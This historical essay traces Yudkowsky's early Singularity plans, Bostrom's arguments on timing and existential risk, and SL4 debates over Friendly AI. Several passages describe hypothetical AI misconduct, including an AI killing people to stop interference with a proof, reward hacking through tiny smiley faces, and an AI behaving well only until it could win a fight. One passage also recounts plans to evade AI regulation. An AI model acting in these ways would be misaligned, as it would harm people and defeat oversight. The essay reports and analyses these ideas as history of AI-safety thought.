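Yudkowsky expected the money to come from foundations and, later, from Silicon Valley millionaires. He thought about $100,000 would start an institute and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. The final stage might need anything from $100 million to more than a billion. He ruled out venture capital because investors would insist on secret code and a profit, and the planet would probably "have fried" before the company went public. Ideally, he would find one donor rich enough that nobody had to worry about money again.

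Yudkowsky also feared his funders. In what he called his nightmare, the seed AI is almost ready when the board, made up of donors who once thought the Singularity sounded cool, loses its nerve. It might stop the research or demand unworkable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He asked who should decide how to program the last AI and answered, "Well, me, of course." More seriously, he wanted whoever understood the machine best to decide. He thought such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal, and that was enough for him. He intended his safeguards to protect the engineers from everybody else. The institute would publish its accounts, including salaries, and staff who disagreed with the board could leave and take the code with them.

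Yudkowsky planned the publicity in stages. He wanted to reach programmers and science-fiction readers first, then *Wired* and Silicon Valley. He estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful Singularitarian. He thought it might be best if the general public never made an issue of the Singularity, though he doubted this was possible. Introductory articles could leave out the more alarming parts, such as rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule, but writers could not state anything they disbelieved, and readers who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived. This is a real ethical rule, but it still let him withhold the part that most people would have objected to.

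Yudkowsky wanted to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He thought a complete ban unlikely in the United States, but he still advised keeping copies of everything offshore and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the worst case, the programmers could go underground and exchange encrypted code anonymously. He had also dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, which had been central to his October timeline, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

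### One text for both camps

The Plan's deadline came from a fear of extinction, although much of Yudkowsky's thinking sounds like that of the optimists. He wanted superintelligence within ten years, considered most opposition technophobia, and looked forward to ending the 150,000 deaths that occur each day. His e-mail signature said that he was voting for Libertarians. Hope explains why he wanted a Singularity at all, and it may be enough to explain his impatience in 1996. But by 2000 he was writing that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get", because otherwise there might be no future.

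The two motives both favor speed only as long as AI is expected to save people. At the death rate that Yudkowsky gave, about 55 million people die in each year of delay. But with six billion people alive, an extra one-percentage-point risk of extinction means 60 million deaths on average, as many as in 400 ordinary days, even if future generations count for nothing. Anyone who came to think that hurrying AI added several points to the risk would have had to conclude, from the same premises, that it was worth waiting for years. Brown and den Otter had already told Yudkowsky that AI was dangerous. He cared about extinction at least as much as they did, but he disagreed with them about which machine would kill people.

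### The Institute

Yudkowsky did not want to run the organisation he had proposed. In the Plan he said he was "extremely reluctant" to be its founder and lacked the personality for it, and he asked readers with charisma and drive to get in touch. According to Timelines, he nevertheless founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins.

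Yudkowsky changed the strategy almost immediately. On 1 September he marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough for a private research team to build one, and he kept the AI industry and the volunteers as a fallback. The Institute began to accept donations in April 2001, after it received its tax exemption.

Timelines quotes the Institute's first stated aim, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", from Form 990, the annual return that American charities file. Charities file the form after the year it covers, so the wording may date from slightly after the founding. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's new term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it becomes more capable.

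## How did the wish for haste turn into a warning?

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to use its power well because he thought that if anything was objectively right, a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what it was and do it. By 2004 he had given up that premise and was warning that a self-improving AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solved the problem of its goals. He still wanted to build a superintelligence and still expected it to decide the future of the human race.

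| | For haste | For the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A superintelligence will be able to do what it likes with the world. | The same. |
| Control | Nobody will be able to overrule it afterwards. | The same. |
| Values | More intelligent minds have better values. | A mind at any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. |
| Result | The first superintelligence will do good, whoever builds it. | It will do good only if its makers know how to give it a good goal. |
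| Advice | Build it as soon as possible, because people are dying in the meantime. | Solve the goal problem first, because hurrying could kill everyone. |

Anyone who believes that intelligence improves values has to accept that a clever mind could discover moral facts and that it would then want to act on them. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, and even if they do, a mind could know them without wanting to act on them, just as an anthropologist can learn every rule of a religion without wanting to obey any of them. Bostrom, who had doubted in 1998 that superintelligence implied morality, later named the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis.

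If intelligence and goals are independent, there is less reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, but one with an arbitrary goal might still ignore people. The argument that it would be dangerous also depends on the claim that almost any goal gives a powerful mind some reason to take what people need or to stop them from interfering. Minsky gave a good example of this in 2000, but Yudkowsky dismissed it.

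### Minsky's example

That year Yudkowsky gave a talk on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, with Minsky in the audience. On 24 October Yudkowsky described Minsky's reaction in an e-mail thread that had begun as an appeal to join the Extropy Institute.

Minsky's example concerned the Goldbach Conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the conjecture "might wipe us all out" to prevent people from interfering with its work. Yudkowsky was paraphrasing and disagreed with Minsky, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the AI's only goal is to find a proof. It estimates a 99% chance of success if people are around, since they might switch it off or want their computers back, and a 99.9% chance if they are not. It would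 then prefer a world without people, even if it felt no hatred and made no mistake in its reasoning.

Yudkowsky thought Minsky had not got very far, and dismissed him "unless something new pops up". He described Minsky's example as a subgoal "stomping" on a supergoal. By supergoal he meant a system's ultimate goal, and by subgoal a goal it pursues only as a means to that end. If an AI works on the conjecture in order to help people, killing them to get the proof would defeat the purpose, and a well-designed AI would notice. This is a fair answer for an AI that already has the right supergoal, but it does not help if the programmers made the proof itself the supergoal, perhaps because they never thought to include anything else.

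In the same message, Yudkowsky reported disagreeing with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher designing a system at the company Webmind. Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly and to operate within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that a designer should prepare for one. Speed matters in Minsky's example because people who have years to watch an AI may notice a bad goal while they can still change it.

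### What "Creating Friendly AI" took for granted

Yudkowsky set out his own solution in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a text of nearly 300 pages that the Institute published on 15 June 2001. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition also covered far more advanced systems, which made the task much harder. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because it would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force, so the AI had to have the right goals.

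By then he had largely accepted that an AI's goals depend on its design. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, and that an AI would not become selfish or rebel merely because humans in its position would. The same argument undermines the hope that it would automatically be kind.

But Yudkowsky still expected intelligence to resolve many moral questions. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The "Dexters" say right and the "Sinisters" say left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. He admitted that he could not think of an interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely in this way. His ideal AI would go further and do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. It would treat its current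 description of the good as a hypothesis, and what the programmers told it as evidence, so it could correct their mistakes.

Yudkowsky's reply to a variant of Minsky's example shows the weak point. In this version, an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, another famous problem in mathematics, converts the whole solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky answered that the story frightens an audience only because everyone listening recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. He argued that people use complicated mental machinery to make such judgements, and that if an AI fully understood that machinery, its designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could predict perfectly that people would object to dying and still prefer the proof. The designers would also have to make it care about people's judgement, and the book's whole approach depended on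 their doing so correctly before the AI became too powerful to correct.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should slow down, either. In his discussion of policy, he gave minus signs to regulation and to relinquishment, which meant deliberately abandoning a technology. He gave a plus only to "selective support", which meant backing the projects that took Friendliness seriously. Goertzel and Drexler both supplied praise for the opening page. In 2001 a person could welcome the theory of Friendly AI without being particularly afraid of unfriendly AI.

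### Smiley faces and the wishes of humankind

Three years later Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes choosing something nice for an AI to do from designing a goal that does not "automatically wipe out the human species". He considered the second the hard part, and gave examples that Minsky would have recognised. An AI rewarded whenever it pleases its users may fill the solar system with ever larger numbers that represent reward, and one trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. The essay also contains an early mention of the paperclip, as something nobody would want an AI to tile the solar system with.

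He had welcomed faster computers in 1996, but now he argued that cheap computing power made it easier for people to stumble on a self-improving AI by trial and error, without understanding why it worked. On the problem of Friendliness, he wrote, "More computing power helps not at all". He had not withdrawn his arithmetic of 1996, but he now saw it as a reason for alarm.

Yudkowsky's objection to short lists of moral rules is partly mathematical. Suppose a person's values are the sum of many components, *U*₁(*x*), *U*₂(*x*) and so on up to *U*₂₄₅(*x*), one for each human drive. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI only rough copies of ten of them, *V*₁(*x*) to *V*₁₀(*x*). The copies will differ from the originals in places, but the larger problem is that the AI lacks the other 235 components. It will sacrifice any amount of these for a small gain in the first ten. Yudkowsky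 did not think human minds worked by adding up functions, and the number 245 was arbitrary, but the example explains how an AI could keep everybody safe and take away their liberty.

Instead, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people really wished for. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky's word for what Fred really wants was "volition". The AI would estimate what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to impose something than to prevent it. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down.

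In the Plan, Yudkowsky had half-jokingly put himself in charge of the last AI. In 2004 he called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. That June he told SL4, a mailing list he had started in 2000, that by launching a Friendly AI, humankind would be carrying out an approximation of its own collective will, and that the AI would not be an outside ruler if it worked correctly. But the programmers would choose the first definition of that will, and nobody else would have a say before they switched the AI on. He conceded that this choice would have a large effect. Within two days of writing the essay, he declared parts of it obsolete, and he said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

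The most widely read version of the warning is Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". According to Timelines, he wrote it in 2005, three years before it appeared in a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to fail. A programmer can choose the wrong goal, or choose a good one but build an AI that pursues something else. His main example was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train AIs on human smiles. While such an AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so its makers think it works. Once it is strong enough, it can manufacture smiling faces without making anyone happy. This challenges the hope in *Creating Friendly AI* that programmers could teach an AI its values and check the results, because good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong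 one will behave.

### Two accounts of the change

Yudkowsky has described his change of mind more than once. In the 2004 essay he wrote that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality, which led him to think he could build a powerful self-improving process and happily let it run. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He said he then immediately asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong on the first attempt.

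He turned twenty in September 1999, so by this account he made the admission in the same twelve months that he published the Plan, founded the Institute and declared much of the Plan obsolete. The dates fit the documents fairly well. His description of the blunder is a less reliable record, because it uses the terms "Friendly AI" and "optimization process", which is not how he put it at sixteen.

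In the autumn of 2008 he gave a longer and less flattering account in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, referring to his former selves by year, as if they were other people. He first takes up Friendly AI as a precaution, in case there is no objective morality for a superintelligence to find. He then fights what he calls a rearguard action against the truth, giving his old theory less and less weight without ever calling it wrong. The real break comes when he stops thinking of a superintelligence as a kind of person and sees it as a physical process that steers the world towards some outcome. Timelines dates the whole change to between 2000 and 2003.

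The documents support the view that Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. If he had fully understood the problem at twenty, he would be unlikely to have dismissed Minsky a month after turning twenty-one, and *Creating Friendly AI* would probably have included an admission that he had been wrong. The 2008 posts have their own bias, though, because he wrote them to teach readers how clever people go wrong, and a dramatic conversion makes a better lesson.

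### The Institute still meant to build it

The Institute still wanted to build a superintelligence after the warning. In 2004 Yudkowsky described success as finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion before "anyone else throws something together". A careful project therefore had to solve the goal problem and still finish ahead of careless rivals who could skip it. Anyone who believes that nearly every other project would kill everyone has a strong motive to hurry, so it becomes extremely important that he judge his own carefulness accurately.

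The Institute's practical record was modest. It launched the programming language Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still looking for extremely bright programmers. In 2008 the Institute gave a grant to found OpenCog, a project led by Goertzel, who had become the Institute's director of research.

The descriptions of its purpose in its annual tax returns, which Timelines collects, show the intention fading gradually:

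| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities), and encourage others to do research |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of survival |
| 2013–2015 | Make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

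There is no clear date on which the Institute gave up on building an AI. Through 2009, it plainly promised in its formal statements to build one. By 2013, this had become a fallback behind research, publicity and advice, but the option was still on the form in 2015, two years after the Institute had changed its name and turned to mathematical research. These formal statements may have lagged behind what the staff planned.

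### Bostrom's route

Bostrom had never relied on the belief that superintelligence would automatically be good, so he did not have to give it up. By 2002 he had included accidents like his park-bench machine of 1998 in a general theory of disaster.

Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* introduced that term for a threat that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked the sudden ways this could happen by how likely he thought they were. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. His example of bad programming is Minsky's again, with a different victim. Someone asks a superintelligence a mathematical question, and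 it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the questioner. Bostrom called this the promotion of a subgoal to a supergoal, close to the phrase Yudkowsky had used to dismiss the problem.

A year later, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", he described a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He thought its makers should give it a supergoal of friendliness or philanthropy from the start, because an AI that has a goal will generally not choose to replace it. Yet he advised building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, for much the same reason as in "The Plan to Singularity". If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could help people survive nanotechnology. Otherwise they would have to survive both in turn.

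### The numbers in "Astronomical Waste"

In the same year Bostrom worked out what delay costs. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the observation that stars are shining on empty planets and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own:

- It has about 10¹³ stars.
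- With mature nanotechnology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
- A human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once, and each century of delay loses about that many lives. That is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer can be a person, he also made an estimate using only biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

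Bostrom first presented this as a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed, then used it to argue that preventing extinction matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might speed up or delay space colonisation by decades. A delay would therefore lose an enormous amount, but only a tiny fraction of what extinction would lose.

Suppose the resources last for *T* years and the chance of surviving to use them is *p*. The expected value is then proportional to *pT*. Waiting *d* years to add one percentage point to the chance of survival is worthwhile if

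(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, or *d* < 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is close to 1, this allows a delay of about 10 million years. If *p* is one half, it allows nearly 20 million. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years" for each percentage point. He concluded that people who want the greatest total of worthwhile lives should minimise existential risk and hardly worry about speed.

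The calculation makes the chance of survival almost the only thing that counts, so whether to hurry AI depends on what improves that chance, and people can disagree about that. If building superintelligence ten years earlier cut the risk of nanotechnological war by five percentage points and added three points to the risk from AI, a follower of *Astronomical Waste* should hurry, but if the two numbers were swapped, he should wait. The 10²⁹ lives lost per second make practically no difference in either case. Yudkowsky could have accepted the whole paper in 2000 without giving up his deadline, or in 2004 as the reason for his fear.

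Speed matters again on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which holds that people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but none to bring extra people into existence. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of some six billion people, a disaster on the same scale as poverty and disease. Bostrom added that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the colonised universe, and thought it unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. To enjoy it, they would have to survive along with humanity, and they are ageing. So Bostrom wrote that someone with this view should give weight to rapid progress and balance the danger of dying of old age against the danger of a general catastrophe.

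One can object that Bostrom's conclusion needs a long and safe future as well as a large one. The 10 million years depend on a civilisation becoming almost perfectly safe once it has spread through space. If it still faces a one-in-a-million chance of destruction every year, it will last about a million years on average, and raising the chance of survival now by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10,000 years, which still leaves plenty of room for caution. But if the annual risk stays at one in a thousand, it will last only about a thousand years on average, and the same percentage point is worth about ten years. People do argue about delays of a decade, so speed matters again at that level of danger.

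Later writers mostly dropped the part about delay. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to argue for concern about the distant future typically mean what is lost by failing to expand into space, or by doing it badly.

### Bostrom on timing in 2026

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the person-affecting view, this time at length, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He was replying to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they expect it to kill everyone. Bostrom answered that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky had used nearly the same figure in 2000 as a reason to hurry. Clark (2026), in the newsletter issue *Import AI 445* of 16 February, summarised Bostrom's argument as a case for going ahead even at some risk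 to the species.

Bostrom compared superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence that cures ageing, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, the launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

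The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the present risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The wait that gives the longest average life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Take a risk that falls by 10% a year. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, it is a little over nine years, by which time about a fifth of today's population has died and the launch still carries a risk of almost 19%.

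In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumed that researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. This assumption usually favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He summarised this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he denied that his models alone supported any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström called this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, he was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. His objection is about more than average lifespan, but even a reader who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic may object to what it leaves out. Bostrom deliberately excluded people who do not yet exist. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had also planned to cover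 the reduction of existential risk, but had left it for later work that "might never get done".

His view was consistent with his 2003 paper, which already linked concern for existing people with speed. But the two ways of counting lead to very different conclusions about the launch with a 19% risk. Waiting any longer would shorten the average life of the people alive at the time, but by the standard of *Astronomical Waste*, another century of waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a single percentage point.

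## What was the SL4 list, and who argued there?

Yudkowsky worked out much of his warning on SL4, a mailing list he started in 2000. Its subscribers included people who helped run the Institute, people who were building AI in their own way, and at least one person who thought the Institute's whole approach was undemocratic.

### Five levels of shock

The name is short for "Shock Level 4". In an essay of 1999, Yudkowsky sorted people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly:

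| Level | Examples of what no longer shocks | Who Yudkowsky expected to find there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
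| 4 | The Singularity and the end of life as people know it | Singularitarians |

In a notice titled *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute told readers they had probably picked the right level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. It recommended the scale for spreading ideas, since careful wording could move people up a level, but did not endorse any level as correct.

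In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had meant the shock levels to measure what people could take in stride, but that nearly everyone used them to measure what people found fascinating. By his own definition, he put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

Neither meaning has much to do with belief. In the discussion *shock levels are point estimates*, a former Singularitarian says he is comfortable talking about any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. The scale could still make believers seem more advanced than doubters. Hanson discussed superintelligence calmly but doubted the intelligence explosion, and a reader who took the levels as a ranking might think that such a person doubted it only because he had not reached a high enough level.

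### A list with a subject

Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000, five weeks after Yudkowsky announced "The Plan to Singularity" and almost six months before he and the Atkinses founded the Institute.

Two years later Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. It was moderated, and advanced topics took priority over "rehashing the basics". Subscribers could take for granted that people might build a superintelligence and discuss what it would do, whereas a newcomer to the Extropians' broader list could reopen any question. SL4 was also freer than the list Yudkowsky had set up for Singularitarians in 1999, where he had banned discussion of ethics. Some of SL4's liveliest arguments were about what an AI ought to value.

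SL4 began on good terms with the Extropians. Yudkowsky invited them to its first live chat, which ran on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. Messages also passed between the two lists. In October 2000, when Leitl was urging the Singularity Institute to reconsider its project, its director, Brian Atkins, forwarded him a message from SL4 that Atkins thought would give him "severe indigestion".

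In the surviving messages, Yudkowsky and Atkins wrote for the Institute, as did Tyler Emerson, its executive director from March 2004. Michael Roy Ames, who had called Leitl's proposal to slow down impractical, was an Institute volunteer. Goertzel was the best-known AI builder among those who posted. He also used SL4 to look for investors. In June 2001 he sent details of a new company to people he had met at the Extropians' fifth conference the week before (Goertzel 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience*).

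Others had no project of their own to promote. Wei Dai, whose website now hosts a copy of the archive, had several exchanges with Yudkowsky that old subscribers still singled out in 2011. Durant Schoon, who defended the Institute's guidelines in 2003, wrote from an email address at the film-effects company Industrial Light & Magic. In October 2004, when members were discussing how Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate, could reach academics, Jeff Medina pointed out that many good journals hide the author's identity from reviewers. Some members also ran role-play experiments on keeping an AI confined and reported the results to the list.

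Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued with Yudkowsky about the limits of a theoretical AI called AIXI, but on a related list about artificial general intelligence. Many discussions ran on both lists at once, so it is easy to misremember who posted on which.

### Goertzel and the ninety-ninth generation

Goertzel wrote the message that Atkins forwarded to Leitl. A subscriber had asked him whether he worried about runaway AI. Goertzel answered that he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil through its own motives, though he did worry about evil humans using it. He reasoned that an AI on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey, and would do well by being useful to people.

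Goertzel added a long extract from a forthcoming book, in which he imagined a society of "Webminds", copies of the program his company was writing. Each would be happier when the others were happy, so they would give one another good answers and share resources. But he saw that one selfish Webmind in a compassionate society could make itself king, and that people would then release more selfish ones. He thought a global authority that admitted only compassionate Webminds would fail because nobody owns the Internet. The remaining option was ostracism, but the honest Webminds would have to recognise the selfish ones, which would learn to fool them. Goertzel thought the result would resemble his miserable years at school, but he doubted it would lead to war.

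All of this assumes many AIs of roughly equal power. Yudkowsky expected one AI to gain power so fast that the others' disapproval would not matter. In October 2000 he wrote that the two men had traded comments on SL4 but were putting off the harder discussion until each had read the other's design.

The arguments resumed in January 2001, and Goertzel (2001) recorded them in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*. He agreed that AIs would probably be mentally healthier than humans, with less aggression and jealousy, but doubted that they would stay friendly. He expected AIs to prefer the company of other AIs, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. Even if no AI had a goal of killing humans, "friendliness to humans" could end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

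Evolution would also push AIs toward indifference. Computing resources are finite and AIs can copy themselves, so the more ambitious ones would tend to spread. In Goertzel's experiments with genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection, the starting point had made little difference to the outcome. If AIs became indifferent more easily than they became friendly, they would end up indifferent whatever starting point their makers chose.

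Yudkowsky questioned the mechanism. Evolution needs imperfect copying, and he asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let the copies become less Friendly. Goertzel replied that an AI trying to improve itself could not always predict the effect of a change, so it would try the change on a clone first. He strongly suspected that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would take care to keep their offspring Friendly, but he "sort of" doubted that the ninety-ninth generation after them would still do so.

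A small calculation shows what they disagreed about. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of losing its Friendliness and never recovers it. The chance that Friendliness survives 99 generations is

0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

and it keeps falling. But suppose each generation is twice as careful as the last, so that the risks are 1%, ½%, ¼% and so on. These add up to less than 2%, and the chance of survival stays at about 98% however many generations follow. Yudkowsky needed something like the second case, in which a more intelligent AI makes fewer mistakes about its own goals.

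In March 2002, Goertzel (2002) gave a reason to doubt it in *Novamente goal system*. He was now designing an AI called Novamente, and Yudkowsky had asked him to explain its goals. Goertzel imagined an AI that makes a small error while changing itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then uses this impaired judgement to check its next change. Greater intelligence would not obviously help, because the AI would use it to pursue a slightly different goal. Its makers also could not simply keep the concept of Friendliness unchanged, because every concept in a mind depends on the others for its meaning, and the others would change.

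As a remedy, he suggested having the AI live among friendly humans. People who often talk to each other tend to keep the same meanings for their words, so the AI might keep a human notion of Friendliness. He did not claim that this was sure to work.

The remedy depends on the AI having many conversations with people as it develops, which is possible if its ninety-nine generations take twenty years but not if they take an afternoon. By May 2003 Goertzel was predicting a "semi-hard takeoff", in words that Hibbard quoted, and he admitted that this was not very reassuring. Either Goertzel had moved towards Yudkowsky's view since 2000, or Yudkowsky had overstated how slow a rise Goertzel expected.

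They also disagreed about when to develop a theory of AI morality. As Yudkowsky once summarised Goertzel's view, programmers would learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, and could not realistically work out an elaborate theory beforehand. Yudkowsky wanted the theory first, because a fast enough AI would leave no time to learn this way.

### Could a machine learn what happiness is?

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed in a 2001 paper that machines be trained to recognize human happiness from voices and body language as well as smiles. He wanted to build that trained recognition into more powerful machines as their source of reward. He thought rules like Asimov's were hopelessly ambiguous, and argued that it would be better to give a machine motives that made it want to behave safely.

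The quarrel began in earnest on 9 May 2003, when Hibbard (2003) attacked the Institute's own design in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He argued that the Institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds in great detail, which only a superintelligence could do. As he read the guidelines, the Institute left it to "programmers" to guide the AI until then. When someone defended the guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from other values.

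Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's alternative on 29 May, in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day. He argued that the AI would make "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and he later made the same argument with smiling faces instead of mannequins. He added that such an AI might behave well only until it calculated that it could win a fight with people. The debate was under way by 2003, although *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay critical of Yudkowsky, dates it from 2006.

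The argument resumed in June 2006 because Yudkowsky was about to use Hibbard's 2001 paper as an example of failure in a chapter on global risk. Hibbard objected that the example was inconsistent because it assumed a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine could easily tell human smiles from tiny smiley faces, but the question was which it would count as *good*. In his example, a machine is trained on three human smiles, marked plus, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked minus. It later encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three tiny smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanotechnological factories. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit the training set perfectly. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to mark the new items plus or minus,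 and nothing in the items themselves shows which one the programmer wanted. A more intelligent machine can detect more differences between the items, but it can't learn from this which differences matter to the programmer.

He also used a well-known story, possibly a legend, about an army program that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard said he had never proposed such a primitive program.

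Hibbard's better answer was that people agree about classifications all the time, or they could not understand one another. A machine rewarded for agreeing with the human consensus, he argued, would learn that a molecular smiley face is not a human. By then he had given up on building in a fixed way to recognize happiness, and since 2004 had proposed a machine that would keep learning to recognize it from people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because a machine rewarded when people agree with it might fill the world with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

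Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the logic, since a machine can know exactly what people mean and still pursue whatever its reward actually measures. But Hibbard was right that nobody had shown this flaw to be fatal to every version of his idea. Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his own 2001 paper. Yudkowsky conceded more about *Creating Friendly AI*, saying he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, and he offered Hibbard a footnote.

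### "There is no divine right of democracy"

Hibbard cared at least as much about politics. His 2003 critique began by charging that the Institute ignored the political process. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, he wrote, but the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations". Corporations would give their machines the goal of profit, and governments the goal of political and military power. He thought only a broad public movement could force them to protect everyone else, through an agency that monitored AI projects and enforced rules. His guess about who would own the computers has held up much better than the Institute's hope that a small team would build powerful AI first.

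In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules from Congress would be completely unworkable. He expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting anyone's good intentions was dangerous.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no supporter of regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard conceded that his argument rested more on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation than on confidence in any rule, but he then wrote a draft.

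On 26 May Hibbard had answered objections to regulation. One was that rules would slow down the careful projects and let an outlaw win. He replied that an outlaw would have to hide its computers, staff and network connections, while a government project might have funding on the scale of the American defence budget, then $0.4 trillion a year. Another was that officials were too stupid to understand the designs. He replied that the Manhattan Project had employed some very clever officials, and that the designers would have to prove their designs safe anyway. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

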